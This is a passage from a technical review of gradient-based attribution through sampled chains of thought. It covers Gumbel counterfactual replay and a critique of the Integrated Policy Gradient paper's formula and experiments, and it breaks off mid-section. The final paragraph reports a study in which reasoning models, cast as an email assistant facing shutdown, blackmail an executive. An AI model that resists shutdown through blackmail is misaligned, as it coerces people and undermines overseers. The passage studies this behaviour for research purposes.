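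Both methods need a lot of compute on a long chain. Tucker and colleagues tested networks with only a few layers of random units, whereas a chain of 4,000 tokens is like a network with 4,000 such layers, since each token depends on the earlier ones. Their layered version keeps the sampled values up to a given layer and relaxes everything after it, which takes one pass per layer. For the chain, this would mean 4,000 relaxed continuations averaging 2,000 tokens each, or as many tokens as 2,000 ordinary rollouts. Averaging 2,000 ordinary rollouts instead would reduce the standard error by a factor of 45.

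A version that needs less compute runs a single relaxed chain alongside the real one, using the same noise. Tucker and colleagues point out that the two paths eventually diverge as the network gets deeper. After that, the relaxed outcome no longer predicts the real one and cannot cancel its noise.

RELAX could avoid the relaxed passes, but its small network would have to predict how each token affects the final outcome. The value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested were poor at a similar task. Even a perfect prediction for each token would leave the noise from everything that happens after that token. Tucker and other colleagues found this limitation in action-dependent baselines a year after REBAR.

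### Exploding gradients

Even if the bias from blends were small, a pathwise gradient would still have to pass back through thousands of steps, each of which multiplies it by another factor. A 1% increase per step would make the gradient about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times larger after 4,000 steps, and a 1% decrease per step would leave almost nothing of it.

The derivative along each sampled path can be large even when the input barely affects the average outcome. For example, suppose we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 radian to an angle $\theta$, double the result 50 times, and take the cosine of the final angle as the outcome. The doublings spread the final angles almost evenly around the circle, so the average outcome and its derivative are practically zero for every $\theta$. The pathwise estimate of that derivative from a single draw is unbiased, but it equals $-2^{50}$ times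 the sine of the final angle, so its standard deviation is about $8 \times 10^{14}$. The score-function estimate is also unbiased. It multiplies the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, by the initial noise, and its standard deviation is about 0.7, even after a thousand doublings.

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *PIPPS*, where they trained controllers by differentiating through simulated trajectories. Their pathwise gradients became very large and pointed in essentially random directions, while score-function gradients were robust. *Gradients Are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure in recurrent networks, physics simulations and learned optimisers. It traces the failure to the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one step with respect to the step before. Products of many Jacobians explode when their largest eigenvalues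 tend to exceed 1 in size.

Gradients through a relaxed chain of thought could both explode and shrink. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an even blend of two tokens multiplies a change in the logits by 2.5, while a blend with 99.9% of its weight on one token multiplies it by 0.01. Attention provides routes between distant steps besides the text, so the overall growth depends on the model. The score-function estimator also becomes noisier in long chains, but its standard deviation grows with the square root of the length instead of exponentially.

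### Models that reason with blended tokens

Some recent models reason without sampling tokens. *Soft Thinking* (2025) replaces each sampled token with a "concept token", an average of the token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. The method requires no extra training, and in the paper's experiments it raised accuracy on mathematics and coding problems while shortening the reasoning. Because nothing is sampled, the result is a smooth function of the activations, at least while the number of steps stays fixed, so an ordinary gradient is correct for it.

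But it is correct for the blended model. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes concept tokens as a way to approximate the sum over all reasoning paths, replacing the sum at each step with one averaged embedding. For a single step, this is exact if the outcome is a linear function of the embedding. If the outcome is again $a^2$ and the two tokens are equally likely, half of the real chains get an outcome of 1, so the average is 0.5, but the blend $a = 0.5$ gets 0.25. Similarly, a model that gives substantial probability to two methods for solving an equation may do well with either and badly with a mixture.

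The evidence on how well unmodified models handle such blends is mixed. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) cites re-examinations of Soft Thinking which found that plain implementations often do worse than ordinary sampling. *SofT-GRPO* also reports that unfamiliar blends can make a model's reasoning worse or repetitive. An attribution computed when this happens would partly explain a breakdown that never occurs in normal use.

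The objection disappears if a developer trains and deploys a model that reasons with continuous vectors. Any randomness could then be continuous noise added to those vectors, and reparameterization would apply exactly, as it does to the normal distribution. Long chains would still be a problem because backpropagating through every continuous step takes so much computation. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* notes that this limited one earlier training method to 6 steps, whereas ordinary chains of thought run to thousands of tokens. If people run the model with sampled text, switching to soft tokens makes the gradient easier to compute, but the gradient then explains a different model from the one they use.

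### Replaying a chain with the same noise

Gumbel-max can also be used without gradients. Because the noise is separate from the model, a researcher can change something and rerun the chain with the same noise to ask what the model would have written.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at every step, alter one token and regenerate the rest of the text with the same random numbers. In one example, a model's original story was about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. When they renamed her Maeve, the new story followed the original almost word for word until she reached the island, but ended with her reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 such edits for each of two 8-billion-parameter models, the regenerated text stayed closer to the original when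 they reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, alter the model instead of the text, which is closer to ablating a unit. They can also start from an existing text whose sampling noise nobody recorded. At each step, they draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token that appears in the text and lower totals for all the others, then subtract the logits to get noise values that could have produced the text. They then run the altered model with that noise.

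Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to edits that should have had no effect on most text. One edit changed a model's knowledge to place the Louvre in Rome. In continuations of random Wikipedia sentences, capped at 25 tokens, this edit still changed about 10–15% of the text, and other kinds of intervention changed more. The researchers attribute much of the divergence to small differences in token choice that accumulate as the model writes. In a chain of thought, those differences can accumulate over thousands of tokens.

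Sharing noise can also make a comparison of two models' accuracy more precise. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with a unit and 50% without it. If each run is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.70. This would fall to 0.30 if shared noise made the model with the unit right whenever the model without it was right. Much of that benefit may be lost once the chains diverge.

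A replay gives a definite answer about one chain, but the answer depends on how the noise produces tokens. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate this with four possible results, which we can treat as tokens A, B, C and D. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% before a change, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% after it. Suppose the original model drew B. One sampler lays the probabilities along a line in alphabetical order and picks a random point. Another does the same but puts D before C. Both reproduce the probabilities perfectly, as does Gumbel-max, but they give different replays:

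| Sampler | Replay gives B | Replay gives C | Replay gives D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Same point, order A, B, C, D | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Same point, order A, B, D, C | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Same Gumbel noise | 77% | 0% | 23% |

Data on how often each token appears can't show which of these replays is right, however much there is. The actual sampling code literally determines which one is right, but the answer may then depend on the order of tokens in the vocabulary, which hardly seems relevant to what a unit does.

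Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. A replay can switch from B to another token only if the change raised that token's probability by a larger factor than B's. This rules out the odd switch to C, whose probability had fallen while B's stayed the same. Other samplers have this property too. Chatzi and colleagues add that top-p sampling can break counterfactual stability, and that whether the property is appropriate depends on the application.

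Gumbel noise also favours the original text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote. Here it raises that probability from 25% to 77%. This makes sense while the altered chain matches the original, but if the altered chain has one extra word, the old noise is attached to the wrong positions and favours "therefore" where the sentence may now need a number.

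The choice can matter a great deal for a whole chain. In the 60-versus-50 example, a correct rollout had a one-in-six chance of becoming wrong without the unit if the same random point decided both runs. Other ways of linking the noise could raise that chance to five in six. Anyone who claims that a unit was responsible for a particular correct answer should therefore name the sampler they assume.

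Reproducing the noise takes care even when the sampler is fixed. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, cut chains at uncertain tokens, substituted the likeliest alternative, and compared the outcomes of continuations from the two versions. Two identical batches of requests with the same random seeds gave different signs for a token's effect in 9–23% of the cases where there was an effect to compare. Differences in how the hardware grouped its calculations caused tiny rounding differences, which were enough to change the result of close draws. When the software kept the order of those calculations the same in every batch, the signs always matched.

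## Integrated Policy Gradient and what its experiments show

Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), which Li and colleagues published in February 2026 and revised in November, combines the score-function estimator with integrated gradients. It keeps the sampled text, whereas relaxations change the model to make its gradient easier to compute. IPG seems to be the only published implementation of Garriga-Alonso's proposal, so its experiments are the main evidence on whether attribution through sampled chains works in practice.

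### The algorithm

The researcher chooses a layer of the model and a set of questions with known answers. The units are either the neurons of the residual stream at that layer or the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on it. For each question, the model generates a small group of rollouts. IPG converts their outcomes into advantages as GRPO does, so in a group of three with two correct answers, each correct rollout gets +0.71 and the wrong one gets −1.41.

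IPG then goes through each finished rollout step by step. It sets the layer's activation vector to one tenth of its actual value, then two tenths, and so on up to the full value. At each of these ten points it computes the derivative of the log-probability of the token that the model wrote, with respect to every unit. With zero as the reference activation, the score of unit $i$ on one question is

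$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n \sum_t h_{t,i}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log p\Big(a_t \,\Big|\, a_{<t};\ \tfrac{k}{10}\,h_t\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $A_n$ is the advantage of rollout $n$, and $h_t$ is the layer's vector at step $t$ of that rollout. (Li and colleagues write the activation outside the average over rollouts, but every rollout has its own activations, so it has to go inside.) Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at some step and its ten derivatives average 0.05. That step contributes +0.07 in a correct rollout and −0.14 in the wrong one, before the division by $N$. A unit therefore scores highly if it made the tokens of correct rollouts more likely and those of wrong rollouts less likely.

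IPG adds up each unit's scores over all questions and keeps the units with the highest totals. To test these units, Li and colleagues multiply the units' activations by a factor $\gamma$ at every step while the model generates new text. A factor of 0 ablates the units, and a factor above 1 amplifies them. The paper's worked examples use 1.1 for the top 5% of neurons and 1.8 for a single sparse-autoencoder feature.

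Most experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with interventions in the middle-to-late layers. Rollouts are sampled in groups of 3 or 5 at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.8. The outcome is either correctness or a score from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

When the outcome is correctness, groups this small provide no signal for many questions. The Qwen model answers 82.41% of the GSM8K test questions correctly. If it had that chance of success on every question, 57% of groups of three and 38% of groups of five would be all correct or all wrong, and so provide no signal. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes such groups even more common. A reward model largely avoids this problem because its grades seldom tie.

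### What the formula estimates

An unbiased estimate requires sampling new chains at every point on the path, but the printed formula reuses chains from the intact model. The GRPO version also uses the same advantage for a given rollout at every point. With groups of five, sampling new chains at ten points would take 50 rollouts per question instead of five.

The difference matters for completeness. Ordinary integrated gradients are complete, meaning that the attributions of all units add up to the total effect of moving from the reference activations to the actual ones. With fresh chains and undivided advantages, IPG would also be complete, and the scores of all neurons in a layer would add up to the model's accuracy minus its accuracy with the whole layer set to zero.

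With reused chains, the scores instead add up to the group average of each chain's advantage times its drop in log-probability when the layer is zeroed. Suppose zeroing the layer lowers the log-probability of every token by 5. If the two correct chains have 400 and 500 tokens and the wrong one has 900, the drops are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,500. Weighted by the advantages, they average about −1,060, which is large and negative only because the wrong chain is long. The true total effect would be about +0.67 if the model never answered correctly with the layer zeroed.

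Completeness therefore fails for the formula as written. The same error can also distort the ranking. A neuron that makes ordinary text more likely will lose credit on questions where wrong answers are long and gain credit where they are short. Subtracting the group's average outcome doesn't remove this bias, because lengths vary within the group.

Top-p sampling adds a similar error. With a cut-off of 0.8, a token with at least 80% of the probability is the only one allowed, so a small change in the logits can't affect the draw and the correct score is zero. IPG's formula includes neither the temperature nor the cut-off. If the code uses the ordinary softmax, a token with 85% probability gets a derivative of 0.15 with respect to its own logit every time it appears, and these contributions also accumulate with length. The formula also omits effects that reach later positions through attention.

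If the code differs from the printed formula, it could avoid all of these errors. Even a biased score may rank units well enough to be useful, and the experiments test this directly.

### Removing the selected units

The clearest result comes from ablation. Setting the top-ranked features to zero cut the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%, while ablating random units reduced it only to 59.8%. The difference between the two ablations is 155 problems, which is too large to be explained by sampling error.

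The damage was also fairly specific. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, the score fell from 12.11 to 10.81 without the selected features and to 9.81 without the random units. If the ablation had broken the model's ability to write, this score should have fallen much further.

Random units are a weak control, though. The sparse autoencoder activates only 32 of its 24,576 features at each token. If the random units were features too, most of them were already zero at almost every token, so ablating them would have changed little. IPG multiplies each derivative by the activation, so it favours features that are often strongly active. A fairer control would ablate features that are as active as the ones IPG selects but have low IPG scores.

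An earlier version of the paper gives further reason for caution. It also reported GSM8K accuracy after weakening the selected units, with different numbers of units selected:

| Units selected | Accuracy when weakened (%) | Accuracy when amplified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 82.41 |
| 10 | 76.72 | 82.94 |
| 20 | 73.24 | 83.85 |
| 30 | 72.71 | 83.78 |
| 40 | 82.18 | 83.85 |
| 50 | 10.69 | 84.60 |
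| 60 | 81.20 | 84.15 |

Since IPG takes units from the top of a single ranking, the top 60 should include the top 50. Yet weakening 50 units nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while weakening 60 lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Perhaps the scaling factor differed between rows, or one of the figures is wrong. The November version drops the column for weakened units.

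Its text still relies on one of those figures. Li and colleagues argue that IPG works with any sensible reference activation, because weakening the selected units reduced accuracy to 10.69% with a zero reference and 21.15% with the average activation, but only to 78.16% with random noise. However, the 10.69% is the outlier in the table, and with 40 or 60 units a zero reference would have looked no better than noise.

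### Amplifying the selected units

Most of the paper's experiments amplify units instead of removing them. If IPG has found units that help the model reason, strengthening them should raise accuracy. Converting the published percentages for the Qwen model back into numbers of correct answers shows how large the gains are:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,319 | 500 | 30 | 198 |
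| Original model | 1,087 | 315 | 3 | 49 |
| Random neurons | 1,093 | 316 | 5 | 53 |
| Neurons with the largest activations | 1,089 | 317 | 6 | 51 |
| Neurons selected by IPG | 1,116 | 329 | 6 | 66 |
| Features selected by IPG | 1,118 | 330 | 6 | 70 |

On GSM8K, the selected neurons raised accuracy from 82.41% to 84.61%, a gain of 29 questions, compared with six for random neurons. The AIME result is much weaker evidence, because the model solved two more problems than the original when random neurons were amplified, and choosing neurons by the size of their activations did as well as IPG.

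On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, amplifying the selected neurons raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 66. The original score, 24.75%, is about the 25% expected from guessing. The gain could mean that the model reasons better, or that amplification changes how it presents its answers, so that the grader recognises more of them.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are less favourable. Amplifying the neurons IPG selected raised its GPQA accuracy from 23.23% to 27.27%, but amplifying random neurons raised it to 27.78%. On MATH-500, the neurons with the largest activations reached 43.0%, against 42.4% for IPG's neurons and 41.8% for the original model. IPG's features did better than its neurons on all four benchmarks, reaching 44.0% on MATH-500 and 29.8% on GPQA.

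Li and colleagues give a 95% interval for each accuracy. Those intervals are far narrower than the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of questions:

| Original Qwen model | Reported half-width (points) | Half-width implied by the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| MATH-500 | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.17 | 10.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.92 | 6.0 |

The reported intervals therefore can't include uncertainty from the choice of questions. They probably reflect variation between repeated runs, although the tests used greedy decoding, which should give the same text each time apart from rounding differences in the hardware. A reader who uses them to judge how IPG would do on new questions of the same kind will be overconfident.

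The GSM8K gain may still be meaningful despite the wider intervals, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. The comparison depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A net gain of 29 would be about 3.6 standard errors if amplification changed 66 answers (5% of the total), but only 1.8 if it changed 264. The accuracies alone can't show which number is closer to the actual count.

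The choice of settings somewhat inflates the reported gains. Li and colleagues searched over the same number of settings for the rival methods and reported the best result, which implies that they also chose IPG's settings from a search. If amplification had no real effect but changed 5% of the answers at random, the best of 20 independent settings would still gain about 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH-500. IPG's neurons gained 2.2 and 2.8. The rival methods' settings were also chosen by search, and those methods mostly gained less, which counts in IPG's favour. However, the random-neuron result is an average over several seeds, so it doesn't show how well the best random set would have done.

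### Correctness and other outcomes

The headline gains closely match those of the version of IPG that uses the reward model. When the outcome was plain correctness, the selected neurons raised accuracy to 84.15% on GSM8K and to 64.2% on MATH-500, where the model solved six more problems than the original. On GPQA they reached 26.77%, the same as random neurons, while the neurons selected with the reward model reached 35.35%.

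Li and colleagues suggest that a reward model captures richer information about the reasoning. Another possible reason is that it gives a signal for almost every group, while correctness gives none when all three or five answers are right or all are wrong. Larger groups would help separate the two explanations. If correctness worked as well as the reward model at 32 rollouts per question, the problem was mostly these unanimous groups. For now, the strongest results concern what a particular reward model scores highly, and only indirectly what makes answers correct.

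IPG can also use outcomes unrelated to correctness. Li and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "double check" in each chain and searched for neurons that increase the count. Amplifying those neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B raised the average count from 113.9 to 156.5 per AIME problem, and the number of problems solved rose from five to six out of 30. The large increase in these words doesn't require long-range influence, because a neuron in a late layer could raise the logit of "wait" at every step.

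In the safety tests, a separate classifier labeled each response as harmless or not. Amplifying the selected units raised the share of harmless responses from 89.52% to 90.27%, and weakening them lowered it to 85.81%. Weakening the units with the largest activations instead lowered it only to 89.05%. As with mathematics, weakening the selected units had a clearer effect than amplifying them.

One of the paper's examples shows why a corrected answer doesn't prove that the reasoning improved. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the DeepSeek model answered 2. After the researchers amplified a single neuron by 10%, it answered 3. But in the altered chain, the model first listed six r's, including one after the A and another after the B, then recounted and settled on three. Li and colleagues describe their interventions as making the intermediate steps more coherent, but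 in this example the final answer improved more clearly than the steps did.

### Comparison with direct ablation and with rival methods

The most direct test of an attribution is whether it picks the same units that matter when researchers remove them. Li and colleagues built a reference set by ablating neurons in groups on a subset of MATH-500, then measured what share of it each method found. Both the reference set and each method's selection contained about 5% of the neurons:

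| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Neuron Shapley | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| AttnLRP | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| IPG | 0.305 | 0.246 |

Neuron Shapley averages a neuron's contribution over many combinations of other neurons, while AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network using fixed rules. If the selection comes from one layer of 1,536 neurons, it contains about 77. IPG would find about 23 of the reference neurons, compared with about 7 for integrated gradients and about 5 for a random choice.

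This is the best evidence that carrying the outcome through sampled chains adds something. Methods that explain an answer within a fixed text did little better than chance, and IPG did several times better on both models. Still, about 70% of the reference neurons on the Qwen model are missing from IPG's list. Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the reference set, so even a perfect method might not reach an overlap of 1. IPG's overlap on the Qwen model also had a standard deviation of 0.113, more than a third of its average.

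Li and colleagues also compared IPG with the same three methods by amplifying the neurons each method selected in the Qwen model. All three raised accuracy above the original model's, and IPG gave the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks. Integrated gradients raised accuracy even though it agreed so poorly with the ablations, which suggests that amplification is a lenient test.

A further comparison, on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, replaces the path from zero with a plain policy gradient taken at the intact model. Li and colleagues argue that the path reduces noise and makes the attributions more faithful. Amplification is the wrong test of this claim, because multiplying an activation by 1.1 is a small change, and the plain gradient already estimates the effect of small changes. The path is supposed to help with large changes, such as setting a unit to zero, so an ablation test would show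 more clearly whether it is worth ten times as many gradient calculations. AIME is also too coarse for a close comparison, since each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Transfer to other datasets and models

If IPG finds general reasoning units, it should select similar ones on different datasets. Li and colleagues measured this overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared units divided by the combined size of the two sets. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 across datasets, so for sets of equal size, half to about two thirds of the units in one set also appear in the other. The equivalent Jaccard index is 0.33 to 0.53.

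That is far more overlap than chance would give for small selections, but shared reasoning is only one possible cause. Some neurons in a residual stream have large activations on almost any text, and IPG multiplies by the activation, so these neurons could rank highly on every dataset. Measuring the overlap between lists chosen by activation size alone would show how much this matters. Comparing two IPG runs on the same dataset would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

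The interventions also transferred to other tasks. Intervening on neurons selected on MATH-500 raised the Qwen model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 19 correct solutions to 35, compared with 25 for the best rival method. This is one of the larger gains in the paper, but the starting score was low, so some of the gain could again come from better-formatted answers. Using neurons selected on HumanEval raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 21.14% to 22.72%. Those questions have five options each, so both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing.

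In another test, Li and colleagues amplified neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at the positions IPG had selected in the Qwen mathematics model, without running IPG again. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.8%. The model solved nine AIME 2024 problems, up from five, and nine AIME 2025 problems, up from four. They conclude that distillation may preserve the original model's reasoning pathways. That conclusion goes further than the result supports, because they didn't test random neurons for comparison, and amplifying random neurons also improved the AIME score in the earlier test.

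Amplifying the neurons that IPG selected also improved a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raising its MATH-500 accuracy from 73.6% to 76.0% and its GPQA accuracy from 27.27% to 34.34%. This suggests that the effect isn't confined to very small models, but here too the only comparison is with the unaltered model.

### How many questions the attribution needs

Li and colleagues varied the number of questions used to select neurons from 1 to 500, then amplified the selected neurons and measured GSM8K accuracy:

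| Questions used for attribution | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.79 | 1,092 |
| 10 | 83.17 | 1,097 |
| 20 | 83.17 | 1,097 |
| 50 | 83.54 | 1,102 |
| 100 | 83.39 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 83.55 | 1,102 |

The paper concludes that the estimates are noisy with 10 questions or fewer and become much more reliable from 20. The accuracies don't show this improvement, since 10 and 20 questions gave the same result. Between 1 and 500 questions, the results differ by at most ten correct answers, which is less than the 14-answer gap between the 500-question result and the headline figure of 84.61%.

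The curve may be flat because a few neurons stand out even in a small sample, so the ranking settles quickly, or because amplifying many different sets of neurons gives similar accuracy. The experiment on reference activations supports the second explanation. When Li and colleagues started the path from random noise, which they regard as uninformative, amplifying the selected neurons still raised GSM8K accuracy to 84.00%, only eight questions short of the 84.60% reached with a zero reference.

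Accuracy after amplification is therefore weak evidence of whether the list of neurons is reliable, because two attributions could select quite different neurons and produce the same score. A more informative experiment would repeat the attribution with fresh rollouts at each number of questions and compare the resulting lists.

### Code, replications and later methods

Other researchers can't easily run these checks yet, because Li and colleagues promise to release their code only once the paper is accepted. The code would also show whether they resample chains along the path and how they handle top-p sampling. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

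The closest later work combines similar ingredients for the opposite purpose. *SAEPO* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to assign credit to tokens during training, whereas IPG uses tokens to assign credit to features. It compares the features at each token with those in other solutions to the same question, and adds the resulting token-specific score to GRPO's shared advantage. The score has a reliability weight of

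$$\rho = \frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{G}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions in a group of $G$. The weight is 1 for an evenly split group, 0.5 when two of eight solutions are wrong, and zero for a unanimous group.

Crediting individual tokens could reduce the noise in IPG considerably, but using these scores would make the attribution partly circular, because the features would determine which tokens matter and those tokens would then determine which features get credit. The score also depends on the token just sampled, so unlike a baseline, it can change the average of the estimate. The attribution would then no longer measure only a unit's effect on the outcome.

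## Whether the gradient predicts what an intervention would do

When Li and colleagues ablated neurons in groups, about 70% of the ones that mattered were missing from IPG's list. Sampling noise and the shortcuts in IPG's formula probably explain part of that mismatch. But even knowing the exact gradient of the expected outcome for every unit in the model would not be enough to predict what an ablation would do, because an ablation turns a unit off and the gradient gives only the effect of turning it down slightly.

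### Slopes and jumps

Let $J(\alpha)$ again be the expected outcome with a unit's gate at $\alpha$. Expanding it around the intact model gives

$$J(1) - J(0) = J'(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}J''(1) + \ldots$$

The gradient is the first term, and the second term depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the gate closes. In the toy case where removing a unit lowers a token's logit from 2 to 0, accuracy falls by 0.23. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.13 and the curvature term adds 0.10, leaving an error of less than 0.01.

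Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same expansion to attribution patching in a single forward pass. They divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate to get a reliability score without running the intervention. In the toy case, the score is 0.76, and the intervention's actual effect is 81% larger than the gradient estimate.

Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A neuron's own activation function is therefore almost useless for judging whether its gradient is trustworthy. Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, while using the whole network's curvature at five points along the path reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

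This correction would be hard to use on sampled chains because its estimate is noisy. If the outcome depends only on the text, the score-function estimate of the second derivative averages $R\,(S^2 + \partial S/\partial z)$ over rollouts, where $S$ is the sum of a rollout's scores. Because $S$ is squared, the noise grows in proportion to the chain's length, while the gradient's noise grows with the square root of the length. In the toy chain of 1,000 coin-flip tokens, the standard deviation per rollout is about 170 even with a baseline, compared with 7.7 for the gradient.

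Curvature at the intact model is also uninformative if the unit is saturated. In the earlier example, where an activation is 3 and its effect levels off at 1, the slope and the curvature are both zero. Attention can saturate similarly. If a head gives one position a weight of 0.001, the derivative of that weight with respect to its attention score is also about 0.001. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a weight $w$ becomes large only once its score rises by about $\log(1/w)$, which is about 7 here. Saturation may not always matter much, though. In the same paper's measurements, patching a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

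### Redundant units

Suppose two attention heads each detect that an addition needs a carry, and each adds 1 to the same internal signal. Later layers need a signal of only 0.8 and ignore any excess. Accuracy is 20% with no signal and rises in a straight line to 90% at 0.8:

| Head A | Head B | Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 | 90% |
| Off | On | 1 | 90% |
| On | Off | 1 | 90% |
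| Off | Off | 0 | 20% |

Turning either head down slightly leaves the signal far above 0.8, so both gradients are exactly zero. Ablating either head alone also changes nothing, so the gradient correctly predicts the effect of each single ablation. But removing both heads together destroys the behaviour, so a researcher who relied on either test would wrongly discard them.

Integrating the gradient while closing both gates together splits the 70 points equally between the two heads. Integrating it for one head while the other stays on doesn't help, because the signal never falls below 1.

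The gradient can also overestimate the effect of removing a unit when other units compensate. Suppose removing one head would lower the score by 30 points if nothing else changed, but a backup head, inactive until the first head's output has fallen by half, then restores 25 of those points. The gradient predicts a drop of 30 points, but ablating the first head lowers the score by only 5.

### Activations the model never produces

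Integrated gradients use many slopes instead of one, but most of those slopes are computed at artificial activations. IPG, for example, scales down a layer's whole vector, and ordinary text may never produce a vector like the scaled one.

The slopes along a single unit's own path add up to $J(1) - J(0)$ however strangely the model behaves in between, provided the researcher takes enough steps and samples fresh chains at each one. But if all units move together, strange behaviour along the path affects how the credit is divided among them.

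Let the expected outcome for two units be

$$J = 0.6\,\big(z_1 + 3\,z_1 z_2(1 - z_1)\big)$$

Accuracy is 60% with the first unit fully on and zero with it fully off, whether the second unit is on or off. The second unit matters only when the first is partly on, which never happens in the normal model. Yet along the common path, each unit gets an attribution of 0.30. The two attributions add up to the correct total, but half of it goes to the second unit, which no ablation would show to be useful.

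### Comparisons in a single forward pass

The best evidence on how much these problems matter comes from comparing gradient estimates with exact interventions in models that predict a single token, where each intervention takes one forward pass. These comparisons suggest that gradient errors are often systematic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in one GPT-2 example. Many components' errors on a single prompt had the same sign, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts.

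Averaging over more prompts therefore leaves much of the error in place. But if the errors recur, researchers can estimate and correct for them. Zhang and colleagues ran exact interventions on a few prompts, calculated each component's typical error and added it to the gradient estimates for new prompts. This reduced the error in components' average effects on a factual recall task by 75–79%. Averaging the few exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times worse than using the corrected estimates.

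The same idea might work for sampled chains, with reruns in place of exact interventions. But the difference between a gradient estimate and a rerun would then include sampling noise from both, so the researcher would need enough rollouts to distinguish the part of the difference that recurs from the noise, which doesn't.

Agreement also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with real patching in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the direction in an instruction was changed, the gradient predicted a larger positive effect than for any other kind of change, but real patching gave a negative effect.

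Another test compares gradients with scores learned by trial and error. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give every component a score, keep the top $k$ components for a randomly chosen $k$, and blend the activations of the rest with those from another prompt. They then adjust the scores to preserve the original behaviour, and repeat this thousands of times. The first adjustment is equivalent, on average, to a form of integrated gradients, so comparing it with the later scores shows what further optimisation adds.

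On a standard benchmark for locating circuits, the method with learned scores got 5.6 and the runner-up got 1.95. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned scores did, but disagreed with them about MLP blocks. Single interventions mostly agreed with the learned scores. But the benchmark gives most weight to large circuits. On a measure that rewards small ones, integrated gradients came close to the learned scores and sometimes beat them.

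### A lost step can come back

Chains of thought allow a kind of compensation that isn't possible in a single forward pass. If an altered model leaves out a step, it can correct the omission by writing the step hundreds of tokens later.

Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time if its chain contains a certain check and 30% of the time if it doesn't. It writes the check at the first opportunity with probability 0.9. If it misses that chance, it writes the check later with probability 0.8. Ablating a unit halves whichever of these probabilities it touches:

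| Intervention | Chance that the check appears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 89% |
| Unit ablated at the first opportunity only | 89% | 83% |
| Unit ablated throughout | 67% | 70% |

Ablating the unit at one position causes a loss of about 5 points, because the model usually recovers, while ablating it throughout causes a loss of about 19. If both probabilities fall linearly as the gate closes, the gradient at the intact model predicts a loss of 8 points. The second opportunity acts like a redundant unit that comes later, hiding the effect of small changes but not making up for large ones. Even an exact gradient would therefore underestimate the effect of ablating the unit throughout by more than half.

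### What happens when researchers remove a sentence

The most detailed evidence on this kind of recovery comes from experiments on text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which the model is a company's email assistant and learns that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains per model that ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they deleted the rest of the chain, sampled 100 new continuations, and used another model to classify the resulting responses.

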